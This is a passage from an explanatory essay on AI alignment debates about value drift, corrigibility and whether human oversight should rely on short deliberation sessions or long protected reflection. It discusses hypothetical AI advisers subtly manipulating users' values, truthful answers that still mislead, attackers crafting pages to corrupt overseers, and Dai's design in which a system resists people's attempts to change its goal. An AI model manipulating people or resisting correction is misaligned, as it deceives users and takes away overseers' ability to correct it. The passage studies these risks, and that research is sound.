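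- Give very wise people more influence, for instance by helping them to gain resources or other people's trust.

The last measure works only if other people can tell who is wise, which is hard if their own values have begun to drift.

In a long reflection, overseers and users would largely be the same people. A deliberator spends fifteen minutes in a session and then goes home to her AI advisers. If the advisers change the whole population's values over ten years, new deliberators will arrive with the changed values. Starting each session fresh won't correct this, because it undoes only what happened inside earlier sessions.

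In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from 2021, Christiano expected many people to keep working out together what they want and how to govern the universe, even after AI had transformed the economy. He pictured a fairly normal life that improves gradually and cautiously. He wouldn't be surprised if people still raised another generation, because they might have no more trusted way to delegate these decisions. The proposal for fifteen-minute sessions doesn't extend to raising a child, which takes about eighteen years of close influence.

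### A target that moves

These people might still be safe if their AI systems were reliably trying to help them. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, doubted that "trying to help" is a clear enough idea to rely on. He imagined a billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide which grandnephews should inherit. The valet can influence the will just by choosing which album goes on top. A fair selection seems to solve this, but if the billionaire decides to leave his money to charity instead and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, his ideas are so vague that the valet could lead him towards low administrative costs, animal welfare or medical research, any of which would fit what he already believes.

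Armstrong argued that banning trickery and threats wouldn't be enough if an AI system could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. He concluded that people would have to judge such a system by where it leads them, which requires knowing what they really value.

Christiano suggested instead judging what the system is trying to do. He would ask it what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admitted it was trying to change his mind in a way he hadn't agreed to, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, it would have to keep the lie consistent through all his further questions, which would be a much more blatant failure than a little persuasion. Armstrong replied that a true answer can mislead too. For example, the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

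Dai described a case in which a completely honest AI system tells Christiano that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he should probably value something he doesn't value now. It offers to go through the arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and in trying to explain them clearly, it also makes them very convincing. Christiano asks every question he can think of, gets honest answers and ends up with a mistaken value.

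Christiano hoped that helpfulness would be self-correcting. Even a system that understands its user only roughly can infer that she would like it to understand her better, so it should accept her corrections. He called this a basin of attraction, because a system that starts close enough to the right behaviour should move closer to it. Dai asked whether the system should serve the user as she was at the start or as she is today. If it serves her as she was at the start, nothing pulls it back once she has changed her mind, because her corrections now reflect her new views. If it serves her as she is today, her corrections may pull it towards what she wants, but the system can also change what she wants.

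For example, suppose the system's model of its user's values gains one unit of error each year, and her corrections remove half of the error that was there before. The error never reaches two units. Now suppose their conversations also shift her values by one unit a year, always in the same direction. If the system keeps up with her, its error still stays below two units, but after fifty years her values are fifty units from where they began. A yearly check of the model's accuracy would not detect this change.

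Christiano chose the current user because only this choice produces a basin of attraction. He accepted that the user, the AI system or anything else in the world could move that basin. He wanted the system to influence the user's values in the way she wants, so that she is no worse off than she would be with normal reflection. If she must settle a moral question quickly, she may get it wrong with or without help. Otherwise the system can be as careful as she would be about irreversible commitments and the risk of drift.

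Dai feared that small errors about how a person wants to change could compound, since each one affects the person who has to correct the next. She may also have little idea of how she wants to change, in which case the outcome depends largely on the system's own tendencies. And caution might not work if everything else is changing quickly. In another discussion, he gave the example of an AI system that does what its users ask, is brilliant at designing nuclear weapons and is only slightly better than people at everything else. If several countries had it, they would acquire the weapons long before they became any wiser.

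When Christiano asked whether AI was a more serious cause of drift than other technology, Dai answered that AI systems will probably come to handle most communication between people. Christiano agreed that this would have a larger effect than past changes in how people interact. He did not agree that it would be unusually disruptive, because a system that is trying to help would also try to limit the effect. He thought that social changes over the past few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter values in ways people didn't endorse. He mentioned new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and the decline of religion.

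Values have never been safe from drift, though nobody can measure how much of the change in past centuries people would have endorsed. That change took generations, and different countries changed in different ways and could learn from each other. But if a few AI systems advise everyone, their mistakes could reach everyone at once. Normal reflection is also a strange standard for people who will hardly ever think without an AI system at hand.

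By the end, Christiano and Dai disagreed more about priorities than about the facts. Christiano granted that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or knew how to train a system to have it. He also agreed that corrigibility leaves open both the problem of value drift and the question of what a system should do when its user doesn't know how she wants to change. He thought such problems worth listing separately but ranked them well below corrigibility. Dai could accept this as long as the people making strategic decisions knew about the gap and other work on it was compatible with Christiano's approach. He was asking for a system as good at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, not one that never makes a moral mistake. Christiano thought that might be difficult because AI may be better at tasks where it quickly finds out whether it was right.

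## How does reflection in short sessions compare with long reflection in a protected setting?

The main alternative to short sessions is to let the deliberator live somewhere calm, away from persuaders, and think about the whole question for as long as she likes. Few real people could withdraw from the world like this, so most versions of the idea involve software copies of people.

### A person with centuries to think

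Christiano proposed something of this kind before he developed amplification. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to specify a goal for a powerful AI system without saying what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The system's designers describe a process that would work out what is good, and the system pursues whatever the process would conclude.

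*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which criticises the proposal, outlines the process:

1. The designers make a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. They specify an environment in which the modelled person will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good.
3. She settles on a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
4. The AI system tries to achieve the highest score.

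Nobody has to run the centuries of reflection. The person's conclusion is well defined even if the reflection never happens, just as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$ is well defined although nobody can count them. The hope is that an AI system could estimate that conclusion.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he added that amplification is a way to train a system, whereas indirect normativity only describes a goal. Developers would still need a training method to make a system pursue that goal, and a system with the right goal might still reason about it unsafely.

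Centuries of reflection also leave plenty of time for values to drift. When Armstrong raised this problem with designs that rely on very long reflection, Dai suggested that the idealised person could spend her first few years working out how to protect herself for the rest. Armstrong wasn't reassured, because he had already found problems in such designs that others hadn't expected, and he thought a person who began reflecting before anyone knew about them would probably have failed.

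Dai worried more about how the reflection would start. A person who thinks alone for even a few years would probably go mad, so she would need to reflect in a group. But somebody has to decide who joins the group, how they interact, how they settle on an answer, and when they may change the rules. A bad choice could corrupt the group before its members learn how to correct the mistake.

Armstrong pointed out that nobody would accept a plan to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and adopt whatever they came up with. People become less critical when the house is a simulation, although a simulation could be far more alienating. He didn't know how he would react to knowing that someone could adjust his emotions and tiredness. Dai replied that the real world may soon be so strange that a virtual one would be safer.

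One participant in their discussion described a more inviting setting. An AI system copies a pleasant town where the water runs and the shops have food without anyone having to work. At least thirty people live there, ideally a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families. They spend about five years on a problem during the developers' one-week lead over their rivals, so the town would have to run about 260 times faster than real time. The participant thought this would probably be safe, but not if people reflected for much longer than a human lifetime.

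### Real people as a means of learning

In 2018 Dai suggested a hybrid approach, in which an AI system learns from actual humans but has as its final goal whatever idealised humans would settle on after reflection. The idealised humans are software copies of people, and the copies live together in a familiar, supportive environment. Nobody outside can manipulate them, and they don't have to face strange situations before they are ready.

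Simulating the idealised humans would take too much computing power at first, so the designers give the system a hint that it can serve its final goal by learning from actual people. If those people later become corrupted, the system may by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want.

Suppose advertisers use AI over twenty years to persuade nearly everyone that privacy is worthless. A system that follows its users' views will then treat privacy as worthless too. Dai's system would work out what copies of these people would think if they had never met the advertisers. It could protect the values of ordinary users, whereas short sessions protect only those of the overseers who train the system.

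Dai wanted the system to start estimating the idealised humans' views as soon as it could, rather than wait until real people began to contradict each other, because real people might all be corrupted in the same direction. He also wanted it to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal.

This resistance is the riskiest part of the approach. If the designers misdescribed the idealised humans, people might notice the bad results but be unable to correct the system. Christiano's corrigible system has the opposite weakness, since it accepts corrections even from people whose values have gone wrong. The better choice depends on which is more likely to be sound, the designers' description or the later population's values, and nobody has shown that anyone can write such a description well.

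### Would protected people know enough?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah at first said that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from far away. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique even though he knew it was unpleasant, but quickly changed his mind when he volunteered to undergo it.

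Christiano replied that idealised people don't have to stay ignorant. If one of them thinks an experience would improve her views, she can choose to have it. Dai added that she can wait until she has found a safe way to have it, while real people often can't choose when they face something new. Shah said this cleared up a misunderstanding and withdrew his claim about trusting real people more.

He still had a narrower worry, which seems justified, that an idealised person might choose not to be waterboarded even though the experience would help her decide what should happen to real people. She might refuse because she would suffer all of the pain while other people would get most of the benefit. A group that can choose its own experiences may therefore remain ignorant of the worst ones.

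Christiano accepted that idealisation can distort someone's judgment. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that she is probably in a simulation and then behave differently, perhaps by trying to please whoever is running it. Dai gave the example of a woman whose considered values include some concern for her own comfort. Her idealised copy may ask for comfort for itself rather than for her.

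The copies may also be poor likenesses. Another participant argued that idealised humans could well be worse than real ones in themselves, because the software might predict a person's behaviour inaccurately or stay sane for only an hour. Their surroundings make them useful. If the early copies last only an hour, long reflection would have to begin as a series of short sessions.

### Different settings, different answers

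*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the philosophical view behind these designs, that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. This view had been something like Carlsmith's best guess about ethics, but he identifies three problems with it: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

Suppose two copies of the same woman each spend a century thinking about Dai's game, in different virtual towns. Both towns are calm and free of outside persuaders, but people in one admire whoever has the most original argument, while people in the other admire loyalty. One copy decides that deleting a duplicate creature harms nobody, and the other decides that every duplicate deserves protection. If both towns are reasonable idealisations, the woman's true values may be indeterminate, with no fact about which copy has found them.

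She could ask an idealised version of herself which town is better, but she would first have to choose a town to produce that version. This is circular, and each version may well recommend the town that shaped it.

The example is plausible. A reader commenting on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggested that a person's basic norms don't settle her moral views, and that her environment strongly influences them, particularly how people around her compete for status. The reader liked Christiano's 2012 design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. But whoever designs the environment still influences the answer.

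Passivity is the problem of waiting to discover what one would value instead of deciding what to value. Carlsmith thinks people can't forever try to approximate who they would become under ideal conditions, and often have to create themselves here and now. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the facts, idealised values can't provide the single authoritative standard some people want. One such assumption might be that reflection in any reasonable setting leads to the same values. People can still correct mistakes about how to achieve what they value, and decide how much authority to give the conclusions of any particular process of reflection.

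Short sessions have these problems too. Asking 80,000 strangers for quick reactions is another way to idealise human judgment, and a different session length or set of questions could produce different conclusions. Operators using either approach would do better to treat the result as advice than as a discovery of what people really value.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Short, narrow sessions | Long reflection in a protected setting |
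|---|---|---|
| A single persuasive argument | A narrow view may break it up, but a time limit hardly helps | The setting keeps outside persuaders away, but participants can still persuade each other |
| Slow drift | Fresh starts prevent it in individuals, but notes can pass it on | It can build up for years or centuries |
| Judging a case as a whole | Mostly impossible | Possible |
| Learning | Only what someone can absorb in one session | Years of study, and experiences people choose when they are ready |
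| Ease of checking | Operators can repeat each small step, but a sound step doesn't guarantee a sound whole | Operators can compare several groups' conclusions, but can't retrace centuries of thought |
| Cost | Very many people, who are available now | Accurate software copies, or real people willing to live apart for years |

In the earlier risk model, short sessions reduce the session length $s$, while a good setting increases $\tau$, the time in which corruption becomes likely. A larger $\tau$ lowers the risk whatever the value of $k$. If a setting makes $\tau$ 100 times longer, the risk falls by a factor of 10,000 when $k = 2$, the same reduction as splitting 10,000 hours into one-hour sessions. When $k = 1$, the longer $\tau$ reduces the risk by a factor of 100, while splitting doesn't reduce it at all. But nobody has measured how a protected setting affects $\tau$, and isolation could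 shorten it.

Thinking for a long time may carry a greater danger than drift. One participant in the discussion with Armstrong worried more about values hardening in the wrong position, as when an old man still holds the opinions of his youth and no longer tests them. A check for changes in values would not detect this. Fresh deliberators would not have had time to harden in this way, though they might arrive with rigid opinions.

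Short sessions are easier to check than long reflection. In another online discussion, a researcher sketched an argument for their safety that resembles mathematical induction. It first assumes that almost no page of text from the ordinary world would corrupt a particular person in an hour. If an hour's work on a harmless page always produces another harmless page, a long chain of such sessions should be harmless too.

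Dai found several gaps in this argument. An attacker with a model of the person and fairly crude software might write a page that corrupts him. One copy could arrive at a mistaken philosophical insight by himself and pass it on to the others. And once people have read the system's answers, those answers influence their next questions, so someone could use a series of innocent-looking questions to construct a dangerous page. The researcher thought these objections reasonable and had no good reply. Still, the argument divides the problem into claims that people can examine, whereas a similar argument for long reflection would have to start by assuming that a century of thought doesn't corrupt anyone.

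Dai doubted that anybody could make a rigorous case for a system that encounters philosophical arguments unless they understood much better how philosophical reasoning works. This doubt applies to both short sessions and long reflection. He wasn't optimistic about getting that understanding, either in the form of instructions for people, who have unknown weaknesses, or in the form of algorithms, which seemed far beyond current knowledge.

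### Mixing the two

A design of Christiano's falls between the two approaches. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines having a few days to answer a question. He may read, write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. He can also consult an oracle, $J$, like Hugh's machine in HCH. If $R[J]$ stands for the answers he would give after a few days with this oracle, then $J$ represents his considered judgment when

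$$J = R[J]$$

This means another round of reflection would leave his answers unchanged. Christiano notes that such a $J$ always exists if its answers may be random, but its existence doesn't guarantee that the answers are good.

Christiano also argued against making the sessions too short. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, even with such an oracle, because she wouldn't know what to ask. He thought he would do no better with only a few seconds for each question. In a few days, he could ask how to approach a problem and take in the answer. This design restores a person's view of the whole question and gives them some time to learn, while the fresh start still prevents drift over many sessions. But a few days are more than enough for a persuasive argument to work and for an adviser to win someone's trust.

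Armstrong suggested limiting the kind of question instead. He thought it much safer to have ten copies of himself spend a week each trying to prove ten theorems than to adopt whatever a copy would do after thinking about morality for 10,000 years. This allows concentrated study and produces answers that other people can check. It offers little protection for moral reflection, though, because moral questions themselves invite people to change their values. One participant in the discussion said he would probably want some value drift if the question was about the nature of morality.

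The same participant proposed running slightly different copies of a person for periods from one week to 10,000 years. Before reading the conclusions, the real person would learn only how closely the copies agree. This precaution makes sense because a conclusion that took 10,000 years to write could be very persuasive. Wide disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the copies' mistakes may not be independent. The design allows very long reflection and does not prevent the drift that comes with it.

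Long reflection and short sessions could also be combined in another way, though this is only an inference from these proposals. A few people could reflect for years, and fresh deliberators could then review their conclusions without seeing the arguments, as suggested earlier. Suppose that 20 out of 100 conclusions are unsound, and that the reviewers reject 60 per cent of the unsound ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. They would accept 72 conclusions, of which eight, or 11 per cent, would be unsound. But 16 of the 28 conclusions they rejected would be sound, so rejected conclusions should be reexamined rather than discarded.

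This design recovers the ability to judge a question as a whole, but a few unprotected people again have most of the influence. The reviewers could also be copies of the reflecting people, made before the reflection began. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, software could preserve entire minds, and people could ask those minds what they thought of later choices. Saved copies could show how far the group had moved, but not whether it had moved in the right direction.

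Sessions could also get longer as confidence grows, though this is again an inference. An operator might begin with fifteen minutes and double the length whenever the participants seem unharmed. After thirteen doublings, a session would last 2,048 hours, or about a working year. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one session in 100 causes corruption, the operator would need about 300 sessions without a single case, and somebody would have to be able to recognise a case when it happened. At the final length, this test would require 300 people to take part for a year each. Longer sessions would gradually give people back the time to learn, but each doubling could expose them to a kind of influence that shorter sessions had not revealed.

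The order of short sessions and long reflection could matter as much as their length. In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano hoped that people could put off most moral deliberation until after the fastest period of technological change. Until then, they could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. Combining this idea with short sessions is an inference, but an operator could use the sessions now to train AI systems and leave the long reflection for later. People would then have time to reflect in calmer conditions, if they still trusted each other enough to do it together.

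Dai feared that an attacker could have AI write several ordinary-sounding philosophical remarks and always send the one that best promoted the attacker's view. Christiano thought that an equally capable AI system could detect that the remarks kept pushing in one direction. But Dai expected such a system to also flag honest people who changed their minds in ways it hadn't predicted. If people used these systems as filters, moral progress would depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to improve them together, because nobody could tell whether a suggested correction was sincere or part of an attack.
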